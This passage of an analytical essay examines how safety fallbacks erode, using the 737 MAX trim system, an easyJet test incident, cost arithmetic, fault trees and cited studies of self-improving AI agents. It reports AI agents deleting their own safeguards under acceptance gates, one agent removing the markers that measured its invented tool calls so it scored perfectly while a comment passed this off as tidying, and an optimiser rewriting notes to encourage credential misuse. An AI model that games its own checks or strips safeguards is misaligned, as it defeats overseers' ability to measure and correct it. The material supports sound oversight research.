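After 153 seconds the crew turned the electric trim back on and made two short nose-up inputs. About five seconds after the second input, MCAS trimmed the nose down for the fourth time, moving the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0. The aircraft went into a dive that killed everyone on board, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after that MCAS command began.

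Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* summarises comments from two bodies that took part in the investigation, America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and France's BEA. Both focus on the crew's actions, which the Ethiopian report covers only briefly. The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews for unwanted trim movements. Boeing and the regulator had issued instructions on this four months before the crash, after MCAS contributed to the loss of a Lion Air 737 MAX with 189 people on board.

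The criticism is partly fair. Lemme points out that those instructions were about using electric trim to bring the stabiliser close to neutral before cutting out the electric trim. Judging by how fast the stabiliser moved when the captain used his thumb switch, another 10 to 20 seconds of trimming would have returned it to 4.6 units, and the crew might never have needed the wheel. But this means the fallback worked only if the pilots first used the powered system to put the aircraft into a state they could manage by hand, and they had to do this with a stall warning shaking the column and a false airspeed on the captain's display.

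### What the regulator restored in 2020

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the conditions for the MAX's return to service in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). New software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS may act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It may never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot control pitch with the column alone.

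With that last limit, MCAS can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. This restores, by a different means, the protection pilots lost when the column switches were modified so that pulling no longer stopped MCAS. Pilots therefore do not need the trim wheel to survive a false MCAS command. The work required by the directive includes rerouting the trim system's wiring and testing the sensors, but not fitting a larger trim wheel or returning to separate cutout switches. The crew may still have to crank the wheel after other failures that leave the stabiliser out of trim.

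Several commenters on the proposal wanted MCAS removed. Others, including the families of the flight 302 victims, questioned its basic design and whether it would be available after a failure, and argued that it needed at least three angle-of-attack readings. The FAA replied that a system has to survive a single failure only if the aircraft cannot continue and land safely without it, and FAA tests had shown that the MAX could fly safely with MCAS off. This reasoning favors automation that switches itself off and leaves the aircraft to the pilots, which is close to Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems should fail obviously.

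The directive also revised the checklists, and the regulators who evaluated it decided that pilots needed special training in a full flight simulator. FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes*, a safety alert issued with the directive, requires simulator operators to check that the trim wheel takes the right amount of force to turn. If the forces are not adequate for the training, they must not use that simulator to teach manual trimming. Otherwise pilots could pass the exercise on a wheel that turned easily and first feel the real load in an emergency.

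### Aircraft without cables

Designers have also openly removed manual control and replaced it with something else. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which direct the control surfaces. The Airbus A320 kept a mechanical link so that, if all of those computers stopped, the pilots could still steer with the trim wheel and rudder pedals while they tried to restart them. On the later A380, Airbus replaced the mechanical link with an electrical backup that has its own control unit and power supply.

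The A380 has no control cables, so its pilots cannot fly it by muscle force. They can still fly it when the normal computers fail, so removing the cables did not remove the manual fallback. But cables work regardless of electrical faults, and the manufacturer has to make up for losing that independence with evidence. Certification rules require it to show that the aircraft stays controllable after every combination of failures that is not extremely improbable, and also when all the engines have stopped. The requirement for stopped engines matters more without cables, because the engines normally drive the generators and hydraulic pumps.

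Such a case depends on the claim that the backup does not share a weakness with the main system. In the British flight-plan failure, the backup shared one because it ran the same software. When the manufacturer removed the cables for fly-by-wire, it had to consider whether the backup was independent. The 737 kept its wheel, which may have made it less obvious that someone needed to check whether pilots could still use it.

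### A check that caused a loss of control

One answer to such doubts is to test the fallback regularly. An easyJet 737-700, registered G-EZJK, came close to crashing during such a test on 12 January 2009. The aircraft's lease was ending, and the flight was both a check after maintenance and a demonstration for its owner and next operator. To test manual reversion, the crew switches off the hydraulics and counts the turns of the trim wheel needed to fly level. The maintenance manual allowed up to 12 turns.

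On a flight to the maintenance base a month earlier, the same captain had needed 11.5 nose-up turns of the trim wheel. That was within the limit, but he mentioned it to the people managing the work. About ten days later, one of them wrote it down from memory as 11 turns nose-down. The maintenance company's planners copied the request onto a work card without a technical review, and its engineers adjusted the elevator tabs in the wrong direction. A second inspection did not catch the mistake. The adjustment was off by the equivalent of about 18 nose-down turns of the trim wheel.

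While the hydraulics were on, they easily overcame the force from the tabs, so nobody could have noticed it. At 15,000 feet the co-pilot switched them off and the nose dropped. The captain pulled with more than 170 pounds (77 kilograms) of force but could not raise it. He rolled the aircraft to one side, as he believed his training required, and then asked for the hydraulics back. The co-pilot did not understand the call, so the switches stayed off. The aircraft reached a descent rate of 20,000 feet a minute and lost about 9,000 feet before the captain levelled it. The crew restored the hydraulics only after that.

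The test also took away some of the crew's means of recovery. The maintenance manual's procedure left the main electric trim on and the rudder powered. The captain found that manual hard to follow and used the airline's own schedule, which he had adapted from an unofficial copy of a Boeing factory test. That schedule switched off the electric trim and left the rudder without power. The trim wheel still worked, but he chose not to use it because he did not want the aircraft badly out of trim when the hydraulics returned.

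The AAIB found four earlier cases in which wrongly adjusted tabs had made a 737 pitch up or down during such a check. One of them involved the same captain. In May 2009 he was co-pilot when a similar check on another of the airline's 737s went wrong, although all three pilots on board were management captains.

Airlines should still test manual reversion because, as the AAIB notes, flying the aircraft is the only way to assess how the tabs affect its trim. Without the test, G-EZJK would have gone back into service with a fallback that made the aircraft dive. The crew would have found out after a real double hydraulic failure, when they could not have restored hydraulic power by turning switches back on. The incident supports a test that the crew can end quickly, using a method that they have agreed on beforehand and that the test itself does not disable. Likewise, a drill in which the hospital's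 clerks process refills by hand should not begin by deleting the AI system's configuration.

### What a reviewer could have seen beforehand

Each of these changes left something that a reviewer could have read or measured at the time.

| Change | What to compare or measure | What the reviewer would have found |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter trimming instructions | The old and new pages side by side | The aim is still there, but the steps for relaxing the column and cranking are gone |
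| New cutout switches | What still works in each switch position | No position stops automatic trim and keeps electric trim |
| Smaller trim wheel | The force at the handle with the stabiliser far out of trim | Whether a pilot can complete a turn |
| Modified column switches | What the pilots can do if MCAS acts on a false reading | Pulling back no longer stops the nose-down trim |
| Tab adjustment on G-EZJK | The captain's written note and the work card | "Nose up" has become "nose down" |

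Three of the five need only a careful reading of two documents or a short list of switch positions, which an agent could do before it approves a change. The work card is the simplest. The captain had written "11.5 NU [nose up] turns reqd." in the margin of his schedule, and one of the two representatives at the base had a copy on his desk, but the man who wrote the request did not see one until after the incident.

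The change to the column switches is harder to catch, even though the reason for it was clear and the loss was explicit. A reviewer who considered only a correct MCAS command would have agreed that pulling back on the column should not stop it. To see the danger, the reviewer had to suppose that MCAS was wrong and work through what the pilots would do next. They would pull back, use the thumb switches, cut out the trim motor and then crank the trim wheel by hand. That last step depends on the instructions and on the force needed at the handle, both of which other people had changed at other times.

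Measuring the force takes a test rig, or a simulator that reproduces it accurately. FlightGlobal's *Simulator tests demonstrate 737 Max manual trim difficulties* describes tests in which, in some situations, pilots struggled to trim by hand or could not do it at all. The same tests would have been possible before the aircraft entered service if somebody had thought to start them with the stabiliser already far out of trim and the motor switched off.

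## Why efficiency measures favour removing fallbacks

A fallback costs money every day and pays only when the automated system fails. Suppose the hospital spends £200 a day to keep its clerks ready to process refills by hand. The AI system fails once in 500 days on average, and each time the clerks save the hospital £450,000 in emergency appointments, overtime and compensation. Averaged over the 500 days, the saving is

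450,000 ÷ 500 = £900 a day,

so the fallback is worth £700 a day more than it costs.

A manager who doubts this runs a 90-day trial and records what the fallback costs and what it saves. If every day carries the same 1-in-500 chance of a failure, the chance that the whole trial passes without one is

(1 − 1/500)^90 ≈ 0.835.

In 83.5 percent of such trials, the manager's figures will show £18,000 spent and nothing saved. An agent told to cut unused resources would have much the same figures when it proposed closing the empty refills queue.

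The average over many trials would be accurate, because the few trials with a failure would show an enormous saving. But the hospital acts on the result of each trial separately. If the manager reviews the fallback every 90 days and closes it after any period without a failure, it has a 16.5 percent chance of still being open after the first review and a 2.7 percent chance after the second. Once it has closed, no evidence against the decision appears until the AI system next fails.

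### How long a trial would have to be

If the chance of a failure is p per day, the chance of no failures in an n-day trial is (1 − p)^n. For the hospital, that chance is still 48 percent after a year and falls to 5 percent after about four years.

Showing that the fallback is not worth its cost would take longer still. It breaks even when p × 450,000 = 200, or one failure in 2,250 days. To be 95 percent confident that failures are rarer than that, the hospital would need more than 18 years without one. Ninety days without a failure rule out very little, since a system that fails once a month on average still has about a 5 percent chance of running that long without failing. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster, for example after software updates, long periods without failures are more common at the same average rate, and a short trial is even less informative.

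The manager mistakenly counts the fallback's saving only if a failure happens during the trial. One way to correct this is to count the expected loss against any proposal to remove a fallback. That loss is p times the cost of a failure that nobody covers. The manager cannot estimate p from the trial, but might be able to estimate it from the vendor's outage history or the experience of other hospitals. A rough estimate is enough, because in this example the fallback would still be worth keeping if failures were four times rarer. A drill can show how much work the clerks would actually get through.

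Instead of setting a price, the hospital could set a minimum level of service and a maximum tolerable outage, then look for the cheapest arrangement that meets both. Gan and Gan point out that this objective differs from minimising expected cost. The difference matters most where a very good automated checker has made human skill look hardly worth keeping.

### Removals that another safeguard hides

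If there had been only one fallback, a failure during the trial would at least have shown how useful the fallback was. When several protections overlap, even a failure may not show how useful a particular one is, because another protection deals with the failure.

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) measured this effect in self-improving agents. Such an agent edits its own harness, which consists of the prompts, notes and tool rules around a fixed model. An acceptance gate then compares the old and new harnesses on a batch of tasks and keeps the edit only if the new harness scores higher. An organisation that approves any change request that cuts costs without raising the error count uses a similar gate.

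The researchers used two simulated environments, each with one kind of harm and four written safeguards.

| | AppWorld | OpsSim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Use apps on behalf of a user, with the help of stored notes | Clear out-of-date cache or lock entries |
| Trap | The note holds another user's working login | The notes suggest a command that would also delete an entry still in use |
| Safeguards | Label each note with its owner; use a login only if it matches the user's own; check the account after logging in; never act for anyone else | Stay within the ticket's scope; ask the owner before deleting; use administrator rights only after a permission error; do a dry run before any broad deletion |

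The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gate rules. In 393 of them, each round tested whether the gate would allow the deletion of one randomly chosen safeguard. In the other 18, a model freely rewrote the text to make the harness cheaper. Most loops lasted up to eight rounds and used batches of 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

So and colleagues also measured harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards in each environment. They counted a combination as protected if the agent did harm in no more than 5 percent of trap tasks. In AppWorld, with their main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either the owner label or the login match was enough on its own to meet that threshold. The other two safeguards reduced harm, but neither was enough alone.

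This means that somebody can delete the owner label without any visible effect as long as the login match remains. That is a masked removal: the loss of one safeguard or fallback does not show because another still works. What the harness loses is margin, the smallest number of further removals or failures that would leave no working protection. For a set of safeguards T with harm rate h(T), the researchers define it as

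m(T) = the smallest |T \ T′| over all subsets T′ of T with h(T′) > 0.05,

where |T \ T′| is the number of safeguards one has to remove from T to get to T′. The full AppWorld harness has a margin of 2, because it becomes unprotected once both the owner label and the login match are gone. After one of them goes, the margin is 1, and the agent behaves almost exactly as before.

The hospital's margin works the same way. If either the AI system or the clerks can keep urgent refills moving on their own, the margin is 2. Closing the queue reduces it to 1 without patients noticing.

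### Why a small audit misses the loss

An obvious precaution is to check the new harness for harm before accepting it. But after a masked removal the harness is still protected, so by definition it does harm in at most 5 percent of trap tasks. The chance of seeing any new harm in k independent trap tasks is therefore at most

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

If a removal adds harm in at most 5 percent of trap tasks, an audit of the four trap tasks in a typical batch has at most a 19 percent chance of detecting it (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). In AppWorld, masked removals added harm in only 1.6 percent of trap tasks, so the same audit would have about a 6 percent chance. If the rate is 0.8 percent, an audit needs about 200 trap tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting the removal.

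A bigger audit does prevent the last protection from being lost. When So and colleagues used 120 trap runs to audit each new harness, none of the six loops ended unprotected, but five ended with a margin of only 1. The harness was safe at the time of each audit, which is what the audit measured.

### Removal by chance and removal for real gains

If a masked removal causes no visible harm, the gate's decision depends on how many tasks the agent completes. In AppWorld the safeguards had little effect on the number of tasks completed, so the decision was mostly luck. A model's results vary from run to run, and a "greedy" gate, which accepts any harness that solves more tasks than the last one, accepted 36 percent of edits that changed nothing and 15 of 24 masked removals. Five of its six loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left. The harness did not get better at its work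 either, since the final versions solved 36 percent of new ordinary tasks and the original solved 40 percent.

A significance test mostly stops this. The "paired" gate runs both harnesses on the same tasks and accepts the new one only if its advantage would rarely arise by chance. It accepted 2 of 42 masked removals, and all six loops stayed protected. But it also blocks most small improvements. It passed an edit with a real gain of 7.5 percentage points only 8 percent of the time, against 96 percent for the greedy gate. Its protection also weakens as the loop runs longer. The researchers project a 19 percent chance of an unprotected harness after 64 rounds.

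The significance test does not help when the safeguard actually slows the work. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per ticket, so asking an owner or doing a dry run could use up the steps it needed to finish. DeepSeek completed 30 percent of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100 percent with none. The paired gate correctly detected that deleting safeguards raised the completion rate. For DeepSeek and two OpenAI models, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was enough on its own, yet the gate accepted its deletion in 15 of 20 proposals made while all four were in place.

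A larger test batch makes this worse. Suppose that asking the owner costs 15 percentage points of success, because some owners never reply, and that deleting the rule loses no tasks the agent would otherwise complete. The paired gate then needs at least five tasks that only the new harness solves, since 0.5⁵ is below its 5 percent threshold and 0.5⁴ is not. The expected number of such tasks is

- 20 × 0.15 = 3 in a batch of 20
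- 40 × 0.15 = 6 in a batch of 40.

A 40-task batch usually provides enough evidence to delete the rule, while a 20-task batch usually does not. At this cost, all six loops with 40-task batches lost protection and all six with 20-task batches kept it. The contrast was a little lucky, because the researchers' simulation had predicted that about two of the 20-task loops would lose protection.

With 120-task batches, the gate deleted safeguards even when keeping them carried a penalty of only 3 percentage points. Five of six loops lost protection at that penalty, compared with none of the 40-task loops. This result is weaker because the researchers drew the 120 tasks from a pool of 60 and counted repeats separately. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances in the 120-task loops.

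A longer trial helps the hospital manager because it gives a failure more time to occur. In the loops, extra tasks only made the estimate of the saving more precise. Adding more traps did not reveal the masked removals either. In one set of loops, half of all tasks had traps, and a gate that checked every one of them still accepted all 17 masked removals proposed to it, with no new harm in the batch.

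### What happened under a weaker model

The lost margin began to matter when the researchers ran the finished AppWorld harnesses with a different model. They included only harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek, so all of them had looked safe. Under Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, harnesses from the paired gate misused credentials in 0.4 percent of trap runs, compared with 30 percent for those from the other gates.

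In one loop, a gate that checked every trap task in its batch accepted three removals in a row, leaving the login match as the only safeguard. DeepSeek then misused credentials in 2.5 percent of runs, which is within the limit, but Qwen3-30B did so in 57.5 percent. Either the label or the login match was enough for DeepSeek, while Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, depended mainly on the label. It misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept the label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 without the label.

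The results for six loops with each gate show that the usual measures reveal little. For the first two gates, the misuse figures include harnesses that had already lost protection.

| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, plus a check of the batch's trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, plus 120 trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
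| Greedy, plus a check with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Qwen3-30B completed only about 5 percent of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so nobody would choose it for this job. Under the two stronger OpenAI models, the gap between the same groups of still-protected harnesses was 2.5 percentage points rather than 30. But if the company that hosts the hospital's AI system goes offline, the IT department might have to switch to a small model on its own machines, and would then need the safeguards that the better model had made redundant.

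The researchers also ran GEPA, an existing tool for optimising prompts, without telling it to delete anything. It left the wording of the credential rules unchanged, but in two of three runs it rewrote the notes template into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek still followed the rules. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one rewritten template and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original harness. Three GEPA runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a reviewer who checked only that the rules were still there would have missed the change.

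### Two remedies and what they cost

So and colleagues tested two ways to keep the margin. One is to freeze the safety text, which lets the agent edit everything else but undoes any change to the safeguards before the test. In four loops with free rewriting, agents completed 72.5 percent of ordinary tasks with this method, the highest rate of any gate tried there. The harm rate was zero under DeepSeek and 1.9 percent under Qwen3-30B. In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected and lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points.

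However, someone has to know which text to freeze. One of the frozen harnesses gained a new tip, outside the frozen section, that discouraged extra account checks.

The other remedy is a gate that tests the margin directly before accepting a new harness. It removes each remaining safeguard in turn and runs 30 trap tasks to see whether the others still provide protection. The gate kept every loop protected in both AppWorld and the three-step OpsSim. The success rate did not fall in AppWorld, but in OpsSim the gate kept loops protected by retaining three safeguards, which lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points.

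The gate counts safeguards but does not examine their wording, so a rewrite can greatly weaken a rule that still appears to be in place. When a model could rewrite the text freely, all three loops under this gate ended with a weaker version of the login match. In another test, a model changed the account check so that the agent made it only when it was already unsure who owned the note. With no other safeguard in place, the original check let harm through in 38 percent of trap runs and the new version in 63 percent.

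### From written rules to clerks

The researchers planted most of the removals themselves to see how gates would respond, so their results do not measure how often working agents lose safeguards. Before the runs, they registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held and 49 failed. None of the failed main predictions reversed a conclusion, but some effects were weaker than expected and two of the harm-checking gates did worse.

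All eight safeguards were written rules in a prompt. Nobody has run the same experiment on clerks, queues or legacy systems, so applying the result to human fallbacks is an inference, based on the fact that both kinds of gate measure normal operation, when the remaining protection is working.

Human fallbacks may be easier to lose than written rules. The rules applied to every trap task, but the clerks act as a fallback only when the AI system stops, so tests of normal operation provide no evidence of their value. A year of lost practice is also much harder to restore than a deleted rule, which engineers can paste back into a prompt in seconds. However, the fourteen clerks can object if they hear that their queue is closing.

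### Losses in refactored and self-edited code

Masked removals also occur in ordinary programming. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had language models revise 24 short programs over ten rounds each. In one case, when a user asked for simpler code, the model deleted a function that validated user input. Two security scanners reported nothing new because the program still passed values to the database in a safe form. But the program had lost a layer of protection that might matter after the next edit.

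An AI reviewer compared the programs before and after the ten rounds. Hidden security weaknesses increased in 12.5 percent of runs without any protection and in 20.8 percent of runs where each change had to pass a security scan. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites, but their figures do not support this, since the total number of lines changed was about 72,000 without the scan and 71,000 with it. The percentages are consistent with 12 and 20 runs out of 96, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison provides no evidence that the scan helped prevent these weaknesses.

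Their own system identifies the functions and checks that security depends on, then rejects edits that remove them. It reduced the figure to 2.1 percent. Like freezing the safety text, it has a drawback, because the model completed 77 percent of the requested revisions, compared with all of them when it was unrestricted.

An agent can also improve its score by removing the means of measuring it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked a coding agent to modify itself so that it would stop inventing tool calls, where it wrote out a command and its result without running anything. They had the program log a special marker with each real tool call, and counted a call as invented if the model produced those markers in its own text.

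After two modifications, one version of the agent achieved a perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The comment in its code described this as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which reads like routine tidying. The best version that didn't cheat scored 1.67.

The score rose because the markers were removed. This was not a masked removal, since no other safeguard made up for their loss. The hospital would get a similar improvement by closing the phone line pharmacies use to report missing refills, because reported errors would fall at once. An agent that proposes to remove a log, an alarm or a complaints channel should not justify the removal with figures that depend on what it is removing.

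*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found a more gradual loss in personal assistants that update their own instructions, memory or tools after feedback. These assistants usually completed more tasks than copies that did not update themselves, but they also committed safety failures that the copies avoided. One kind was "guardrail erosion", in which an assistant starts to act with less authorisation or confirmation than before. The results show that useful updates can cause such failures, but not how often, because the researchers searched for tests that the updated assistant failed and its copy passed.

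### Cutting costs without forbidding work

Some researchers now warn their agents about this problem. *ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has one agent reorganise the files, tools and notes that another agent works with, to lower the cost of that agent's tasks. The optimising agent sees the costs but not the grades. For two sets of bug-fixing tasks, its instructions include a warning that a rule that removes work "always looks like a pure win", because the damage appears on bugs the agent never ran.

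They tell it to save effort by giving the other agent better information, never by limiting how often that agent may search or check. Before keeping a rule, it must consider a task on which the other agent's first guess was wrong, and drop the rule if that agent could no longer recover. The hospital can apply the same test to the refills queue by asking whether it could still recover if the AI system had got a prescription wrong or stopped altogether.

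Across five benchmarks, the method cut costs by an average of 48 percent, with similar or better pass rates. This is evidence that large savings need not come from removing checks. Much of the saving came from indexes, summaries and ready-made commands, which spared the agent from repeating the same searches. But Li and colleagues did not compare runs with and without the warning, so they cannot say how much it contributed. In the same instructions, they also pushed the agent in the opposite direction by telling it that its team would lose its funding if it did not cut costs by at least 20 percent.

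The method still let some mistakes through. On one benchmark, the optimising agent sometimes judged answers by their length or keywords. This often hurt performance on new tasks, so the researchers changed the instructions to stop it. On another, the agent built a tool that split database commands at every semicolon, including those inside quoted text. The fault appeared in the first step and went unnoticed until the fifth. The agent using the tool could not tell that the tool had corrupted its commands, so it attributed the errors to its own work and spent money redoing it.

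### Harms that strong models avoid anyway

So and colleagues' own tests provide the best argument against worrying about masked removals. When they looked for further harms to study, they found that strong models avoided several without being told to. In a simulated shop, they deleted the rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before changing a customer's records, but DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. In a test of hidden malicious instructions with no safeguard, four kinds of attack succeeded in only 6 of 240 runs. In a privacy simulation, the agent leaked nothing in 72 runs.

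For such harms, a written rule may add only length, and deleting it may be right. The argument also gets stronger as models improve. If the hospital's AI system failed once in 3,000 days instead of once in 500, the clerks would cost £200 a day and save only £150 on average, so on cost alone the hospital should remove the fallback.

However, when a model's default behaviour makes a rule redundant, it also masks the rule's removal, and the model's developer controls the protection that remains. An update or a switch to a cheaper model could change that behaviour without anyone at the hospital filing a change request. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend testing the harness again after every change of model. A more careful model also does not help the hospital when the company running it has an outage. The failure rate in the calculation has to include those outages, which tests of the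 model's behaviour do not measure.

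## How individually harmless steps add up to the loss of a fallback

Suppose an AI system pays emergency money to an insurer's customers after a flood or a fire. It reads each claim, checks the policy, decides an amount and instructs the bank. If it fails, the claims office has two manual ways to pay claims, and either can provide the minimum service within two days, the longest tolerable outage.

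On the desk route, claims handlers assess the claim, record it in the legacy claims system and upload a payment file to the bank. On the field route, loss adjusters, who inspect damaged homes, check the customer's cover against a weekly list from insurance brokers, then fill in a paper form and write a cheque. The forms come in printed pads, and staff can print more from a template on the shared drive.

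Over a year, the office approves five change requests. The margin in this table counts only the manual routes, because people need them only when the AI system is down.

| Change | Desk route | Field route | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | Works | Works | 2 |
| 1. Delete the form template | Works | Works | 2 |
| 2. Stop the brokers' list; adjusters phone the office, where anyone can look up cover in the legacy system | Works | Works | 1 |
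| 3. Withdraw the unused right to upload payment files | Broken | Works | 1 |
| 4. Move the claims handlers to the sales team | Broken | Works | 1 |
| 5. Switch off the legacy system | Broken | Broken | 0 |

The first change removes a spare. The second seems just as harmless because adjusters can still confirm cover, but it leaves both routes dependent on the legacy system. The third breaks the desk route at once, because the bank would need a week to restore the right. This is a masked removal, like those in the experiments on self-improving agents, because the field route still works and the office could still cope with an outage.

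Whoever files the fifth request, to switch off the legacy system, can truthfully write that no claims handler has logged in to it for months. The request looks like routine cleanup because the system was part of the desk route, which no longer works. The adjusters need the system only during an outage, when they phone about cover, so the login records don't show this need.

Only the fifth change removes the fallback, since people could take over before it but not after it. That is partly due to the order of the changes. If the office had switched off the legacy system first, the adjusters would still have had the brokers' list, and stopping that list would have removed the fallback. An agent that checks only whether people could still take over will approve the first four changes and object to the fifth, when the office has already lost most of its protection.

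### Which combinations of losses end manual service

An earlier warning requires knowing which losses would together leave the office with no manual route. Engineers work this out with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the failures that could cause it. The diagram joins failures with an OR if any one of them is enough to cause the outcome, and with an AND if all of them are necessary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a textbook on the method, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

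After the second change, the claims office has no manual route if it loses

(handlers OR legacy system OR bank upload) AND (adjusters OR legacy system OR forms OR cheques).

A minimal cut set is a combination of losses that causes the outcome but would not if any one of them were left out. The legacy system appears in both brackets, so its loss is a minimal cut set on its own. The other minimal cut sets are the six pairs that combine one of the two other desk parts with one of the three other field parts. Losing both the legacy system and the cheque account would also end manual service, but that pair is not minimal because losing the legacy system is enough.

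The margin is the size of the smallest minimal cut set. The office started with twelve minimal cut sets, of which nine were pairs and three were triples. Each triple consisted of a desk part, the printed pads and the template. Deleting the template turned the triples into pairs, so the margin was still 2. The second change created the first cut set with a single member, which reduced the margin to 1.

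The margin misses some of the damage, since it stays at 1 when the third change breaks a whole route. Suppose that each part has an independent 2 percent chance of being unavailable when the AI system fails. The chance that neither route works is then:

- 0.35 percent at the start
- 0.46 percent after the first change
- 2.2 percent after the second
- 7.8 percent after the third and fourth.

The jump at the third change occurs because the number of single-member cut sets rises from one to four: the legacy system, the adjusters, the pads and the cheque account. An agent that flagged every new single-member cut set would have stopped at the second and third changes.

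It would still have approved the fourth change, because the handlers are not in any cut set once the desk route has stopped working. But before that change, the office could have repaired the desk route by asking the bank to restore the upload right. Afterwards, the office also has to bring back the handlers and perhaps retrain them. To catch this, a reviewer has to record how long each broken route would take to repair.

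The 2 percent figure is invented. The assumption that failures are independent is optimistic, because a flood that causes a rush of claims could also keep adjusters off the roads and handlers at home. The fault tree also needs a complete list of parts. If nobody has recorded that adjusters now depend on the legacy system, the calculation will wrongly show that the field route is still available after the fifth change.

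### Measuring each change against yesterday

A fallback can also shrink while all its parts remain. Suppose the claims office can pay 200 claims a day by hand and its minimum service is 120. Its managers adopt a rule that no change may cut manual capacity by more than 10 percent. Ten changes follow. One moves some adjusters to other work, another adds questions to the paper form, a third shortens the hours of the cheque desk, and so on. Each cuts the capacity at the time by exactly 10 percent, so each one passes. What remains is

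200 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 70 claims a day,

or 35 percent of the original capacity. The fifth change took the office below its minimum service, from 131 claims a day to 118.

The rule fails because it compares each change with the capacity left by the previous one. This baseline drops with every approval, so the rule slows the loss of capacity without limiting the total. Smaller cuts only delay the result. If each cut is 1 percent, the office falls below 120 claims at the 51st change, which an agent filing one request every working day would reach in about ten weeks. The rule also encourages managers to split large requests, since a manager who wants a 40 percent cut can get it by asking for five successive cuts of 10 percent.

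A fixed reference prevents this. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the same ten proposals, each of which would cut the remaining capacity by 10 percent.

| Rule | First proposal rejected | Capacity after all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Lose no more than 10 percent of yesterday's capacity | None | 70 |
| Stay within 10 percent of the original 200 | Second | 180 |
| Stay at or above the minimum service of 120 | Fifth | 131 |

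The second rule is simple but may protect capacity that nobody needs. The third uses the minimum service as its reference, which is closer to what matters, but it lets the office use up nearly all its spare capacity before anyone objects. Under either rule, somebody has to revise the reference when the work changes. If the insurer doubles its customers, 120 claims a day may no longer cover the urgent ones. Managers should revise the reference in a separate decision, so that approving a change never also lowers the reference.

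A moving baseline is less dangerous when the rule measures distance from a fixed limit. Draft guidance from NEI (2011), the American nuclear industry's trade association, includes such a rule for changes that would raise the radiation dose from an accident. An increase counts as minimal if it uses up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the dose stays within a separate fixed guideline.

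In the claims office, this rule would let each change remove 10 percent of the remaining capacity above 120 claims a day. The first change could cut 8 claims a day, the next about 7, and after ten changes the office could still pay 148. Capacity would never fall below the minimum service, however many changes followed.

Comparing each drill with a fixed reference also makes drills more useful. A drill that measures manual capacity only to within 15 percent cannot reliably detect a single 10 percent cut. It would easily detect a drop from 200 claims a day to 70, but only if somebody had kept the result of the first drill.

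### Rasmussen's account of drift

The arithmetic assumes that every change reduces capacity. If about half of them added capacity, the office might stay near 200 claims a day. Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gives a reason to doubt that the changes would balance this way. It describes people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident may happen.

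Within that space, people vary how they do a job to suit the day's conditions, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers ask for lower costs to avoid economic failure, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures push this variation towards the third boundary, and people may not notice when they reach it.

Overlapping defences make the boundary of safe operation harder to see, because each can hide the loss of another. Rasmussen pointed out that whether it is safe to breach one defence depends on whether people in other departments have breached the others. He therefore expected such defences to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever cost pressure dominates.

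His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added by the shipyard, the excess loads that truck companies routinely carried, and too many passengers all affected the ship's stability. Operations managers moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route and put crews under time pressure, and the docking procedure changed. The people who made these decisions worked in different places and at different times, much like those who changed the 737's manuals, switches and software. Rasmussen argued that preventing the final error would probably only have delayed the accident until something else set it off. Similarly, the claims office would gain little by refusing the fifth change if the cheque account were due to close a month later.

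He doubted that safety campaigns could provide lasting protection, since they work only while they continue to counter the pressure for lower costs. He also warned that people may use up an extra safety margin by adapting to it. He preferred to identify the boundary explicitly and show it to the people who make the decisions. In the claims office, that would mean attaching the list of cut sets and the current manual capacity to every change request.

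Rasmussen's account is weak as a prediction. His cases are accidents that investigators examined afterwards, and any accident with several causes can look like the end of a long drift. He did not compare them with organisations that faced similar cost pressure and had no accident. He also gave no rate of drift and no way to tell how close an organisation is to the boundary. If the claims office keeps both routes for ten years, a supporter can reply that some counter-pressure was strong enough or that the drift is not finished. Rasmussen credited safety campaigns and similar efforts with the high level of industrial safety at the time, so drift is not inevitable.

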